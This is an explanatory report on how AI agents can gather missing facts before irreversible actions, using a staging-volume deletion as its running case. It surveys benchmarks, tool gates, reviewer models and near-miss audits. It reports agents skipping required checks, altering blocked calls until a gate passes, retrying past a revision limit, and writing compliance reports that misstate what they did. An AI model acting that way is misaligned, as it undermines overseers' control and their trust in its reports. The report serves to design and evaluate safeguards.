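GPT-6 Astra came closest to asking for all the facts it lacked. On the easier tasks, it requested an average of 1.0, 2.1 and 3.1 facts when one, two and three were missing. The other models averaged 0.2 to 0.6 requests when one was missing. On the harder tasks, which involved databases and many files, Astra asked for almost nothing and the others asked for nothing. An agent that asks for missing facts on simple tasks may therefore stop asking on complicated ones.

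An agent that looks first may still need to ask a question before it can finish its lookups. It cannot check what is connected to the volume until it knows which volume the engineer means, so it has to list the volumes, ask, and then inspect the chosen one. The early lookup also improves the question. In a typical failure in *PersonaCUABench*, an agent asked which year the user meant. All four simulated users answered 2025 or 2026, but the website had data for 2024, and all four runs failed. If the agent had checked the site first, it could have told the users which year was available.

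Sometimes records only suggest an answer. In *iPrefBench* (2026), a test of agents that operate a user's phone, the agent is supposed to infer a detail if the user's past activity shows a consistent pattern, and to ask if the detail depends on the current occasion. That is reasonable for routine errands, but a habit is weak evidence before an irreversible action, because this occasion may be the exception. If the engineer has always kept the volume and deleted only the files, the agent can offer that as the likely answer in its question, but it should not record it as a fact. The agent should also ask when two records contradict each other and neither clearly overrides the other.

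When a person has already answered, the agent should not ask again. In an example from *Fara-1.5* (2026), a user tells an agent to complete and submit a feedback form but leaves out a required comment. The agent enters the ratings it was given, asks for the comment, and submits the form without asking permission again. A deletion needs more caution, because the lookups may reveal something the person did not know when giving permission. If the agent finds a billing job on the volume, the engineer's original permission is no longer enough.

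Repeating a value back to someone can also help. *EVA-Bench* (2026), a test of voice agents, does not penalise an agent for confirming a code, date or sum of money that the caller has just given, since speech recognition can get these wrong. An engineer choosing from a list of similar volume names can likewise pick the wrong one, and a confirmation that includes the volume's size and creation date gives the engineer a chance to notice.

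### The probing pass in openJiuwen

An agent can gather much of the information it needs before it starts work. *Towards Hyper Agents for Long-Horizon Computer Use* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness from Huawei's openJiuwen team that does this for agents operating desktop software. Yu, Zhang and colleagues argue that agents leave optional information unread when it matters most, because an agent consults it only when it knows it is missing something.

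The harness first records the state of the machine, including the installed applications, the open windows, the files on the desktop and the date. A separate probing agent then reads the task and loads notes on the applications involved. It inspects the files, settings and programs that the task names, and writes down what it saw and what it could not confirm. It can make at most 20 model calls, plus one more if it has not reached a verdict.

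The probing agent also judges whether the task is possible. To end the task as impossible, it must supply findings and a reason. If the task continues, the main agent receives the probing agent's notes as a briefing. The harness repeats this briefing at the end of the context before every model call so that the facts stay in view during a long run.

When the probing agent quotes a rule from the notes, the harness replaces the quotation with the full paragraph it came from, and drops any quotation it cannot find. This keeps the rule together with its conditions. For example, "Engineers may empty staging volumes" means something different if it is followed by "unless another team owns the data". The same step would be useful in any intake that draws on written policy.

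The harness scored 93.5% on OSWorld-Verified, a set of 361 desktop tasks, with all its mechanisms switched on and Claude Opus 5 as the model. Anthropic's own agent scored 83.4% with the same model. To test what the probing contributed, Yu and colleagues removed it, along with the record of the machine and the preloaded notes, and reran 50 tasks. The agent solved 47, while the full harness had solved all 50. In two of the three failures, the agent missed a convention that the notes explained, for example that "the current directory" meant the directory of the open terminal. In the third, it wrongly concluded that the task was impossible.

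Three tasks in a single run is weak evidence, since some tasks pass on one run and fail on the next. The test also cannot separate the value of inspecting the machine from the value of reading the notes, though the two failures over conventions suggest that the notes mattered more. This is a reason for an intake to have the agent read the organisation's rules and naming habits as well as check the state of the system.

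The design has two weaknesses that matter more before a deletion than in a desktop test. The probing agent can run commands, and the only safeguard against it changing anything is an instruction. An intake should give the agent read-only credentials instead. The harness also checks only that the findings exist, so a confident but mistaken finding can end a feasible task.

### When the answer arrives

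A correct fact can arrive too late to help. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* measured this on 84 of the altered tasks from LHAW. The agents could not ask questions. Instead, a message from the user supplied the missing fact, for example that the result should be a CSV file. The message arrived after 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of the number of actions the same model had needed with full instructions.

The researchers, at the accounting firm PwC, expected the value of an answer to fall as the agent committed itself to work that depended on the missing fact:

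Value of the answer at time t ≤ value at the start × (1 − share of dependent work already done)

An agent that does not know the goal may build the wrong thing from its first step. If it knows the goal but not which file to use, it can still do other parts of the job and may find the file by exploring.

The table shows how often agents succeeded in at least one of three attempts. The number in brackets is how many combinations of task and model each row covers.

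| What was missing | Full instructions | Told at 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Never told |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Goal, MCP-Atlas (18) | 80% | 78% | 50% | 44% | 39% | 39% | 40% |
| Input, MCP-Atlas (28) | 57% | 46% | 36% | 36% | 32% | 25% | 33% |
| Goal, software repairs (21) | 83% | 86% | 81% | 67% | 81% | 71% | 46% |
| Input, software repairs (24) | 83% | 100% | 92% | 79% | 79% | 75% | 63% |
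| Constraint, software repairs (31) | 81% | 81% | 74% | 74% | 74% | 68% | 56% |

On MCP-Atlas, learning the goal 10% of the way through a task restored almost all of the lost success, while learning it at 70% restored none. These tasks take only 6 to 20 actions, so 10% means the first or second action. The researchers conclude that learning a missing input remains valuable until about halfway through a task, but on MCP-Atlas most of the benefit had gone by 30%, and the remaining three percentage points amount to about one combination out of 28.

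On the software repairs, however, an agent that learned the goal at 70% still succeeded far more often than one that never learned it. The claim in the paper's abstract that any answer after the midpoint is worse than none is therefore overstated. On the office tasks, learning the goal at any point made no clear difference, perhaps because agents succeeded on only 20% of them even with full instructions.

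The samples are small throughout. The fall from 78% to 39% on MCP-Atlas is from 14 combinations to seven, and results from different models on the same task are not independent. The safest conclusion is that earlier answers are usually better, and that their value declines faster on some tasks than on others.

In a separate test, three models each ran 100 sessions on the office tasks and could ask questions whenever they chose. GPT-5.2 asked in 52 sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23, on average halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. The models had a strong hint to ask, because the prompt said that critical information might be missing and instructed them to ask for it.

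The researchers judge that these questions came late when the goal was missing. They base this on results from other tasks, since an early answer about the goal did not help on these tasks. Still, a model that is halfway through before it asks what to produce has probably wasted some work. When the missing fact arrived 90% of the way through the office tasks, up to 21.7% of the agents' earlier actions were ones they did not take with full instructions.

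### Gaps that appear along the way

An agent cannot ask everything at the start if it does not yet know what is missing. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) presents 300 tasks built around this difficulty, half on repairing software and half on writing a database query. Annotators put three to five gaps in each task by removing a fact, making a request ambiguous or adding a contradiction. In one task, for instance, the agent has to find the number of "quick pit stops" in motor races, but nothing specifies how short a quick stop is. Each gap has one definite answer, which the agent cannot find in the files or realistically guess.

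The agent can ask questions of a simulated colleague, a language model that answers only questions that target one of the gaps. The colleague replies "irrelevant question" to anything else, including questions that are too broad. The agent has to resolve every gap to pass.

Trinh and colleagues score the agent's questions with a measure they call Ask-F1, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of questions that target a real gap, and recall is the share of gaps that the agent asks about.

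Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Ask-F1 is low if either precision or recall is low. An agent that resolves four of five gaps by asking 50 questions has 80% recall but 8% precision, so its Ask-F1 is 14.5%.

The first two columns of results below show the share of tasks each model solved in at least one of three attempts.

| Tasks and model | Solved with full information | Solved when it had to ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
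| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Database, GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% |
| Database, GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% |
| Database, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% |
| Database, Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% |
| Software, GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% | 33.2% |
| Software, GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% |
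| Software, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% |
| Software, Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% |

Success fell from 67–91% to 1–39%, partly because agents had to resolve every gap. An agent with an 80% chance of detecting each gap would find all four in a task only 41% of the time if the chances were independent, and no model came near 80%. Recall was lower on software than on databases for Gemini and Claude, which Trinh and colleagues attribute to the models' knowledge of common engineering practice. A model can fill a gap with a plausible default based on that practice without detecting that it has guessed.

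Noticing a gap was not always enough either. Opus 4.6 sometimes reasoned that a database task was impossible and submitted an empty result anyway.

To check that the gaps emerge during the work, the team gave Opus 4.6 the database tasks and the simulated colleague but no way to inspect the database. Its recall fell from 61% to 11%. Recall fell least for contradictions, since the conflicting statements often appear in the request itself. The result shows that a model may be unable to ask a good question about a system it has not yet seen. It does not show how often gaps surface late in ordinary work, because the team designed the tasks that way.

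Newer models do much better. On Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* leaderboard in early December 2026, Meta's Muse Wonder 1.0 led with 79.7%, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 77.3%. GPT-6 Astra scored 65.3% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 59.0%. These appear to be shares of tasks solved. Opus 4.6 scored 38.3%, higher than in the paper, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable. Within the leaderboard, the improvement is large but uneven, as the newer GPT-5.6 Sol scored 32.3%.

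The top scorer on HiL-Bench still fails a fifth of the tasks. Half of HiL-Bench's tasks come from an earlier version of SWE-Bench Pro V2, where Scale Labs reports that the best agents solve about 99% of the fully specified software repairs. So the remaining failures on HiL-Bench probably have more to do with missing information than with programming skill. Trinh and colleagues improved a smaller model's questions through training, so models can get better at asking.

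Ask-F1 is a poor target for an intake before a costly action, because it gives unnecessary questions and missed gaps similar weight. Suppose one agent asks 16 questions and finds all four gaps, while another asks two questions and finds two gaps. The first agent scores 40% and the second 67%. At $5 a question, the first agent costs $70 more, which is worth paying to find two more gaps before a deletion that could cost $50,000.

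### Reconciling early questions with late gaps

The two studies seem to give opposite advice, since an agent that asks immediately may not know what to ask, and one that explores first may settle on the wrong goal. Much of the conflict goes away if the agent makes a short read-only pass and then asks its first questions before starting the actual work. A written list should help further by showing the agent which gaps to look for. Neither study tested such a list, and Opus 4.6 had none when its recall fell to 11%.

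The agent should ask about goals and limits in the first round of questions. A wrong goal can waste all the work that follows. A missing limit may cause no visible trouble, so the agent should ask what must stay untouched even if nothing it finds in the system suggests a limit. HiL-Bench's simulated colleague rejects questions this broad, but a real colleague may well answer with an example, such as the billing records.

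Facts about safety, by contrast, are useful right up until the irreversible step. Learning that the volume holds billing records is as useful a second before the deletion as an hour before. The agent therefore needs another check immediately before that step, to catch gaps that emerged during the work and facts that have changed since it recorded them.

An agent should send its questions together where possible, because a person would usually rather receive one message with three specific questions than three interruptions. HiL-Bench, by contrast, rewards agents for asking one thing at a time, since its simulated colleague resolves at most one gap per question.

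### Trusting the answer

A person's answer is not always more reliable than a record. The simulated users who named 2025 or 2026 were honest about what they wanted, but they did not know what the website contained. If the engineer says staging-02 holds only test files, the agent should record that as the engineer's belief and still search the volume.

Each item also needs an answer from someone in a position to know. The engineer can say which volume to clear, but only the billing team can say whether it still needs its records on that volume. An agent that sends every question to whoever gave the instruction will often get a quick reply from the wrong person. If the right person does not reply, the item stays "unknown", even if others are confident of the answer.

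Answers can also carry hostile instructions, as Siegel (2026) warns in *When AI Agents Ask, Attackers Can Answer*, so the agent or its harness has to check where each answer came from.

### Two rounds for the staging volume

For the deletion in the staging case, the work might run in this order:

| Stage | What the agent looks up | What it asks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| On receiving the instruction | The volumes with "staging" in the name, their owners, and the rules on keeping data | Nothing yet |
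| Before any other work | Nothing new | The engineer: which volume, delete the files or the volume, and what must stay untouched |
| After the engineer's choice | Connected systems, files on the volume, and backups | The data's owners: whether anyone still needs the files |
| Immediately before the deletion | Connected systems, files added since the search, and whether the backup is still there | Anyone affected by a change since their answer |

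The agent contacts the owners only after the engineer has chosen a volume, since otherwise it would trouble the owners of every candidate. If replies are slow and there are only two candidates, it may be better to contact both sets of owners at once.

The final round should be short. The engineer does not need to choose the volume again unless someone has since renamed or replaced it. But if a new billing file has appeared since the owners agreed to the deletion, their agreement did not cover it, so the agent has to ask them again.

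## Making the intake binding

A good list doesn't help if the agent goes straight to the deletion. An organisation can put the requirement in four places: the agent's written instructions, a workflow that takes the agent through fixed stages, a second model that reviews each call before it runs, or a precondition gate on the tool.

### Instructions, stages and a gate in a simulated bank

In *Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows*, Lim, Bin Sharudin and colleagues (2026) tested three of the four on agents that serve a bank's customers. The agents must verify a customer's identity before changing any record, which amounts to an intake with a single item. Another language model plays the customer in each of the 97 tasks. A task counts as a violation if the agent made any record-changing call before verification succeeded.

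The written instructions were three "skill files", a few thousand words on banking procedures, conversation and searching the bank's documents. The staged workflow was a program that moved the agent through greeting, triage, verification, planning and execution, with separate instructions and a limited set of tools at each stage. The gate let the agent work as it liked, but intercepted any call to change a record before verification and returned a request to verify.

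The table shows two of the five models, in the version of the test where the agents received the right documents from the start.

| Control | Haiku 4.5: violations | Haiku 4.5: tasks solved | DeepSeek-v4-Pro: violations | DeepSeek-v4-Pro: tasks solved | DeepSeek-v4-Pro: cost per task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 41.7% | 25.0% | 4.3% | 46.2% | $0.009 |
| Skill files | 15.6% | 15.6% | 5.4% | 48.4% | $0.012 |
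| Staged workflow | 11.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% | 20.0% | $0.016 |
| Gate on the tool | Not tested | Not tested | 0% | 49.0% | $0.022 |

The skill files prevented most of Haiku 4.5's violations, but the agent also solved fewer tasks. They made no real difference with DeepSeek-v4-Pro, which already rarely broke the rule. Lim and colleagues tried ten combinations of model and document supply, and the skill files clearly reduced violations in three, all of which had violation rates above 12% without the files. Written instructions can therefore help an agent that often skips a step, but not reliably enough for an irreversible action. The general warning about missing evidence that Lin and colleagues tested helped even less. The skill files did make the details of record-changing calls more accurate in all ten combinations, so there is reason to keep written guidance alongside a stronger control.

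The staged workflow should have made violations impossible, but it allowed some because it checked the stage of the conversation rather than the record-changing call itself. On each turn, the program estimated which stage the conversation had reached. If that was the execution stage and the customer was still unverified, it sent the agent back to verification. When the program misjudged the stage, for instance by classifying the conversation as general advice, a call could go through unchecked. A workflow for the staging volume would have the same flaw if the agent could run the delete command while the program still classified the stage as listing volumes.

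The stages also hindered the agent. DeepSeek-v4-Pro filled in 53.3% of its record-changing calls correctly under the workflow, down from 72.2% without it. It also repeated a failing call four or more times in a row more often. With a smaller DeepSeek model that had to search for its documents, the workflow increased violations from 2.1% to 9.5% of tasks.

With the gate, none of the agent's 467 record-changing calls ran before verification. That follows from the design, so the more informative result is that the agent solved as many tasks as before. The gate more than doubled the cost by making some conversations longer, but the extra 1.3 cents per task is trivial next to most losses that would justify an intake. The main weakness is that the gate had little to prevent, since DeepSeek-v4-Pro broke the rule in only four of 93 tasks without it. Nobody has shown that a model like Haiku 4.5, which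 the gate would interrupt far more often, would recover from the interruptions as well.

Lim and colleagues count a transfer to a human adviser as a record-changing call, so some of the violations may have been harmless. A gate that holds back these transfers would leave customers who cannot pass verification without help, so the agent must always have some way to reach a person.

The violation rates also depend on which model plays the customer. Qwen3.5-Flash broke the rule in 32.0% of tasks with a weaker model in that role and in 10.4% with a stronger one. An organisation therefore can't assume that a published rate will hold for its own users.

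### A second model that reviews the call

Identity verification is clearly recorded in the bank's system, so code can check it easily. Other items appear only in the conversation, such as whether the engineer asked to delete the files or the whole volume. A second model can judge those items from the conversation.

Kang and colleagues sent each proposed change in their airline tests to a separate instance of the agent's model, along with the conversation, the policy and a checklist. The reviewer either allowed the change or returned a short message naming the missing step. The share of tasks that agents solved in all four attempts rose from 46% to 58% for GPT 5.4, from 72% to 78% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 48% to 60% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT 5.4 reached only 50% when it reviewed its own changes using the same policy and checklist. When the separate reviewer had the policy and the tool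 results but not the conversation, none of the 104 runs that required a change succeeded.

The same study tested code that checked each call without seeing the conversation. It raised GPT 5.4's result to 52% but lowered Sonnet 4.6's from 72% to 58% and Gemini's from 48% to 44%. Kang and colleagues attribute the drops to wrongly blocked changes and to unchanging error messages, which led agents to retry blindly.

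The code had to enforce a whole policy, whereas the bank's gate checked one recorded fact, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) found a similar difference between individual gates. They added four small gates to the airline's tools, including one that stopped an agent from changing a record it had not read. Success rose from 29.6% to 42.0% for GPT-4o-mini, an older budget model, and the gain held up in a second set of runs. Almost all of the gain came from a gate on cancellations, which was right all 161 times it intervened. Another gate was right only 5% of the time. A company therefore has to check the accuracy of each gate separately, because a good average can hide a gate that mostly blocks legitimate work.

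A reviewing model also doesn't reliably enforce rules that could be written as code. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) reports that agents broke data-access rules in 58.6% of runs with a reviewer and in none when software enforced the rules at the tool. Most intake items are harder to write as code than data-access rules, so a reviewer may do better relative to software on an intake.

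### How JevAct checks a call

JevAct, the system from *Think Before You Act* that turns a policy into yes-or-no questions, combines code with a second model. At run time it works in four steps:

1. **Propose.** The agent writes its next message, which may include a tool call.
2. **Trigger.** If the message would change a record or hand the customer over to a person, JevAct holds it back. Anything else goes ahead.
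3. **Check.** For a change, code compares the call with earlier tool results, such as dates and amounts. A decision model, which returns probabilities instead of text, answers the questions that depend on the conversation. For a handover, this model looks for troubleshooting steps that nobody has tried or ruled out.
4. **Commit or revise.** A message that passes goes ahead. Otherwise JevAct discards it, tells the agent what was wrong and lets it try again.

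The table shows the share of tasks that agents solved in all three attempts, for the six models that took both tests.

| Model | Phone support: without → with JevAct | Airline: without → with JevAct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | 11.4% → 17.5% | 36% → 46% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.5% → 80.7% | 72% → 76% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 28.1% → 34.2% | 48% → 44% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 28.9% → 51.8% | 42% → 50% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 57.9% → 81.6% | 74% → 76% |
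| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 53.5% → 68.4% | 68% → 66% |

Two more models took only the phone-support test, and both improved. One of them, Claude Opus 5.5, rose from 74.6% to 82.5%. Agents in this test mostly fail by giving up too early, so the handover check may explain much of the gain, but the experiment did not isolate its effect. The gain disappeared when a different model played the customer. Results on the airline tasks were mixed, and with only 50 tasks, each one accounts for two percentage points.

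A smaller test on the airline tasks, with one attempt per task, suggests that the code accounted for most of the improvement. GPT-4.1 succeeded on 50% of tasks without JevAct, 57% with the decision model's questions alone, 68% with the code alone and 72% with both. Sending back every change once, whether or not it was faulty, left success at 50%. But in a related test with gpt-oss-120b, sending back every change helped as much as the real checks did. Some of the benefit of a gate may therefore come from making the agent reconsider.

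The decision model objects only when it is very confident, so it rarely stops a correct call but misses many wrong ones. On 260 airline calls that the researchers labelled, it objected to 32 of the 101 wrong ones and two of the 159 correct ones.

JevAct's biggest weakness as a model for required intake is its revision budget. An agent gets two chances to revise a record-changing call and one to revise a handover. After that, its next message goes through without a check. An agent can therefore make a faulty change by attempting it a third time after two objections. JevAct tells the agent after the second objection to reply to the customer instead, but doesn't enforce this. The limit prevents a mistaken check from stalling a conversation forever, which is sensible when the agent is changing a phone plan but dangerous when it is changing a storage volume. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) describes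 a safer design, in which the call stays blocked after the agent runs out of retries, and a person receives the full history.

### A gate for the staging volume

A gate needs a third outcome between yes and no, because a missing fact calls for a different response from a fact that rules the action out. *Hallucination as Exploit* (Zhang, Zheng and Yang, 2026) describes such a gate for agents that act on screenshots and web pages. The gate returns "allow" if accepted evidence supports every required fact, "ask" if the evidence is incomplete but the action is reversible, and "block" if the evidence contradicts the action or lacks a required source.

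Emptying a volume may be irreversible, so in the version below, "ask" never lets the deletion through. It holds the command until the agent supplies the missing facts.

```
gate(command, intake):
    # Runs before any command that empties or deletes a volume.
    # If the gate itself fails, the result is BLOCK.

    if the agent has tried three times without adding a fact:
        send the full record to a person
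        return BLOCK

    if an owner has refused,
       or the volume holds production data,
       or a duty to keep the data still applies:
        return BLOCK, with the item and its source

    open = items that are missing or "unknown", and items whose source
           is neither a tool result nor a reply from the right person
    if open is not empty:
        return ASK, with the open items and who can answer them

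    if the command's volume or operation differs from the intake:
        return BLOCK, with both versions

    changed = items that differ when the gate looks them up again
    if changed is not empty:
        update the intake
        return ASK, with the changed items

    use up the owners' agreement
    return ALLOW
```

At 14:06 in the staging case, the agent has not yet established whether the volume holds production data, so the gate returns "ask" and names the billing team. If the team replies that the files are last year's invoices, the gate returns "block" on the next attempt. If the search finds no production data and the billing team agrees to the deletion, the gate repeats the lookups whose results could have changed and allows the command if none have.

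The wording of a rule determines what happens when information is missing. *NOMOS* (2026), a system that turns written policies into gates, distinguishes rules that forbid a call while something is true from rules that hold a call until something is true. If nobody has looked for production data, "Block if the volume is known to hold production data" lets the deletion through, while "Block until a search has found no production data" stops it. The pseudocode contains a rule of the first kind, but its check for open items prevents the call from going through when an answer is missing.

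The harness should fill in the record, so the agent cannot invent entries. NOMOS accepts facts only from tool results and the user's messages. Zhang and colleagues also bar the component that proposes an action from certifying the facts that permit it. The agent can still choose which searches to run and whom to ask.

The owners' agreement covers a single attempt. If the deletion fails halfway, the agent needs their agreement again before retrying. NOMOS also limits each confirmation to one attempt, because an agent that retries on its own can end up making a call very different from the one the user approved.

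Designers must also choose what the gate does when it breaks. Reddy and colleagues let a call through if their gate crashes, so that a bug cannot stop legitimate work. For permanent deletions, the gate should refuse the call if it crashes. *LEANGUARD* (2026) goes further and also refuses any call whose effect it cannot determine, including general shell commands. This is inconvenient, but an agent with a shell might otherwise delete the volume without using the gated tool. The alternative is to give the agent credentials that can delete volumes only through that tool.

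### What a gate cannot establish

Even a gate that accepts only sourced values cannot verify that they are true or that the list is complete. The search for production data might look for file names containing "invoice" and miss a compressed archive called "backup_old". The result "no matches" would be accurate, and the gate would accept it. When a person answers an item, code can confirm who replied but not whether they checked, and people who get many such requests tend to approve them without checking.

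Zhang and colleagues express the remaining risk as an upper limit on the chance that a gate allows an action because of something the model merely asserted:

P(wrongly allowed) ≤ P(the list omits a fact that matters) + P(the call gets around the gate) + Σ P(a check accepts a false fact)

The sum covers the required facts that are false. Suppose the only such fact in the staging case is "no production data", and the search misses the billing records 5% of the time. If the list has a 2% chance of omitting something important and the agent has a 1% chance of getting around the gate, the total risk is at most 8%. These figures are invented, and real ones would be hard to estimate, but the formula still shows which risks an improvement would reduce. For example, a better search reduces only the last term, and improving the gate does not reduce the first.

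### Counting near misses

A company that judges its intake by accidents may take a long time to notice that its agent skips checks, because a skipped check usually causes no accident. *Near-Miss* (Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues, 2026) measures how often agents skip a check and still reach the correct result. In its simulated airline, a customer says that they booked a flight this morning and want to cancel. The airline allows cancellation within 24 hours of booking, and the agent cancels without looking up the booking date. If the customer told the truth, the final record is correct and an ordinary test gives the agent full marks.

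The researchers turned the airline's policy into code that checks each record-changing call, then replayed this code on the logs of finished runs. Whenever the code needed to look something up, a program searched the earlier part of the log for that lookup or an equivalent one. If the agent had made neither lookup but the run still ended correctly, the researchers counted the run as a near miss.

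Across six models, 8 to 17% of the runs that included a record-changing call were near misses. Agents most often failed to check a flight's status before moving a passenger onto it. Models that broke the policy more often did not clearly have more near misses, so a company cannot infer one rate from the other.

The audit needs checking too. One of the researchers labelled about 400 runs by hand and found near misses in 7%. The search program written by Claude Sonnet 4 matched these labels exactly, but the one written by GPT-5.1-Codex reported near misses in 17 to 20% of runs because it often failed to recognise lookups the agent had made.

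The result also depends on which steps count. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) looked for any breach of procedure and found one in 48 of 58 perfect-scoring runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an old model. Some breaches were minor, such as doing a sum without the required calculator tool. An audit of an intake should count only lookups that could have changed the decision.

Controls can make near misses more common. In the tests by Kang and colleagues, the code that could not see the conversation raised the share of near misses among Sonnet 4.6's completed changes from 14.7% to 35.5%. They suspect that agents altered the details of a blocked call until it passed, without making the missing lookup. Their reviewing model reduced the share to 4.2%. But in a later test with GPT 5.4, the share was 32.5% with the same reviewer, 25.4% with a plain agent, and 15.6% with *PolicyGuide* (2026), the same researchers'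 system for guiding an agent through the whole workflow.

To audit the deletion intake, a company could take last month's uneventful deletions and check each log to see whether the agent made the required lookups on the same volume before running the command. If the company does this before installing the gate, it also learns which deletions the gate would have stopped. LEANGUARD's rules, replayed on customer-service runs that had no guard, would have denied 33 calls that had gone through and changed a record. Once the gate is in place, an audit based on the gate's own list will find almost nothing, because the gate already requires every lookup on it. The auditors then need a list from someone else, such as one based on recent incidents.

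A run counts as a near miss only if it ended well. Lin and colleagues measured the rate of premature action, which is a useful second figure because it includes runs that failed.

### Signs that an intake has become hollow

An intake can pass its gate every day and still have stopped doing its job. The agent's own summary is a poor guide. *HANDBOOK.md* (2026), a test of agents working under long written policies, describes agents that skipped a check and carried on as if it had passed, then wrote detailed reports of their compliance. Auditors should compare the intake record with the raw log instead:

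| Sign | What the log shows |
| --- | --- |
| Invented answers | A value with no matching lookup or reply, or identical wording across many records |
| Ignored answers | A fact that should have stopped the action, followed by the action |
| Stale facts | A long gap between lookup and command, or a change to the volume in between |
| Repeated retries | The same command again with different details and no new lookup |
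| Rote replies | Owners who agree within seconds, whatever the question |
| No friction | Months without an "unknown" or a blocked command |

*AgentAbstain* (2026) examined runs in which a tool result contained a reason not to act, such as conflicting evidence or a newly discovered risk. In 27.6% of these runs, the agent received the result and acted anyway, while in only 1.2% it acted before the warning could appear. A gate that only requires the lookup would have stopped few of these failures, so the gate must also act on what the lookup returns.

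Stale facts and retries are easy to miss because the task often succeeds anyway. *Prefix Executability* (Rezaeian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) checked whether every call in a run was valid when the agent made it. Invalid calls included those that used an outdated identifier or skipped a precondition. On one benchmark, GPT-5.4 reached the right result in 94% of tasks when following an unchecked plan, but only 47% of its runs were valid from start to finish. When a verifier checked the plan first, the share of valid runs rose to 94%.

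The last sign in the table, a gate that never blocks an action, is ambiguous because the agents may already be careful. A company can test the gate, for example by putting a file of fake billing records on a spare staging volume, asking the agent to clear the volume, and checking whether the intake reveals the file.

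## Training agents to notice what is missing

Besides constraining an agent with an external gate, developers can train it to notice missing facts and ask about them even when no gate requires it to. Ordinary training tends to teach agents to act without checking for missing facts.

### Why ordinary training favours guessing

Much of an agent's training is reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the behaviour in high-scoring attempts more likely. The score usually depends on whether the agent completed the task. Trinh and colleagues point out that an agent that happens to guess a missing requirement correctly can then score as well as one that asked.

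Suppose an agent has a 60% chance of picking the right staging volume to delete, and that success scores 1 and anything else scores 0. If nobody in the training environment answers questions, guessing scores 0.6 on average and stopping to ask scores 0. Destroying a production database also scores 0, the same as leaving the task unfinished. Guessing would score worse than stopping only if a wrong deletion scored below −1.5.

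When a simulated user answers, asking should be the better choice, because a reply turns a 60% chance of being right into near certainty. But a model that almost never asks has few chances to learn this. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, trained a small model to answer queries about financial tables, with a simulated user available throughout. When they rewarded only the quality of its answers, the trained model asked about just 8.7% of the ambiguous queries.

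### Rewarding questions that find a gap

Trinh and colleagues tested whether a different reward could teach a model to ask. Their measure of good questioning, Ask-F1, is a poor reward by itself because the program can calculate it only at the end of an attempt, which tells the model little about which questions helped. They replaced it with a sum that scores each question as well as the overall result:

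Reward = 0.3 × questions that target a gap − 0.1 × irrelevant or repeated questions + share of gaps asked about

If a task has four gaps and the agent asks five questions, three of which each reveal a gap, it earns 0.9 − 0.2 + 0.75 = 1.45. The formula gives no credit for solving the task, so an agent that asks nothing earns zero.

The formula penalizes over-asking only lightly. With four gaps, finding a new one adds 0.55 to the score and a wasted question subtracts 0.1, so a question raises the score on average if it has more than about a 15% chance of finding a gap. Asking at that threshold would be annoying in everyday work but reasonable before a high-stakes deletion.

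The team trained one version of Qwen3 32B, a model with 32 billion parameters, on 120 database tasks and another on 120 software tasks, then tested them on 30 new tasks of each kind. According to *HiL Bench*, Scale AI's summary of the work, Ask-F1 rose by 28 percentage points on databases and 17 on software, and the models solved more tasks. Training on one kind of task also improved questioning on the other, though by less.

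Trinh and colleagues conclude that the model learned a general ability to detect uncertainty it cannot resolve alone. Transfer from one kind of task to the other supports this, but both kinds used the same simulated colleague and the same tool for asking, so the model may partly have learned that asking this colleague helps. The experiment also cannot show whether the trained model would refrain from asking when nothing is missing, because every task contained at least three gaps.

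### Rewarding what the reply adds

Li, Wu and Meng's method, CIGAsk, does not need a list of the gaps in each task. It scores a question by how much the user's reply helps a second model predict the right answer. This second model is a frozen copy, meaning that training never changes it. The information gain from a question is:

Information gain = log P(right answer | conversation with the reply) − log P(right answer | conversation without the reply)

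In one example, a user asks for a company's operating loss carryforward, and the table gives figures for both 2018 and 2019. A model told only that it may ask questions responds, "Could you provide more context?" The user repeats the query, and the model gives a wrong total. The CIGAsk model asks which period the user means and, after the user answers 2019, gives the right figure.

Suppose the frozen copy gives the right figure a probability of 0.4 before the reply and 0.8 after it. The information gain is ln 0.8 − ln 0.4, or about 0.69. CIGAsk multiplies this by 0.3, so the question earns about 0.21. The vague question earns nothing if the probability stays at 0.4. CIGAsk limits the gain to between −0.5 and 2 before multiplying, to keep a single reply from dominating.

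This reward can improve only the questions a model asks, so the researchers added a bonus for deciding correctly when to ask. The model gains 0.3 for asking about an ambiguous query, and loses 0.3 for failing to ask about an ambiguous query or for asking about a clear one. It gets no bonus for answering a clear query directly.

The table shows results for a model with seven billion parameters on 1,952 test queries. The answer score measures how closely the model's wording matches the correct answer, with 100 as a perfect match.

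| Method | Answer score | Asked about ambiguous queries | Asked about clear queries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Instruction to answer directly | 31.2 | 0% | 0% |
| Instruction to ask first | 17.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Instruction to choose whether to ask | 48.1 | 32.9% | 41.0% |
| Training on example conversations | 58.1 | 0% | 0% |
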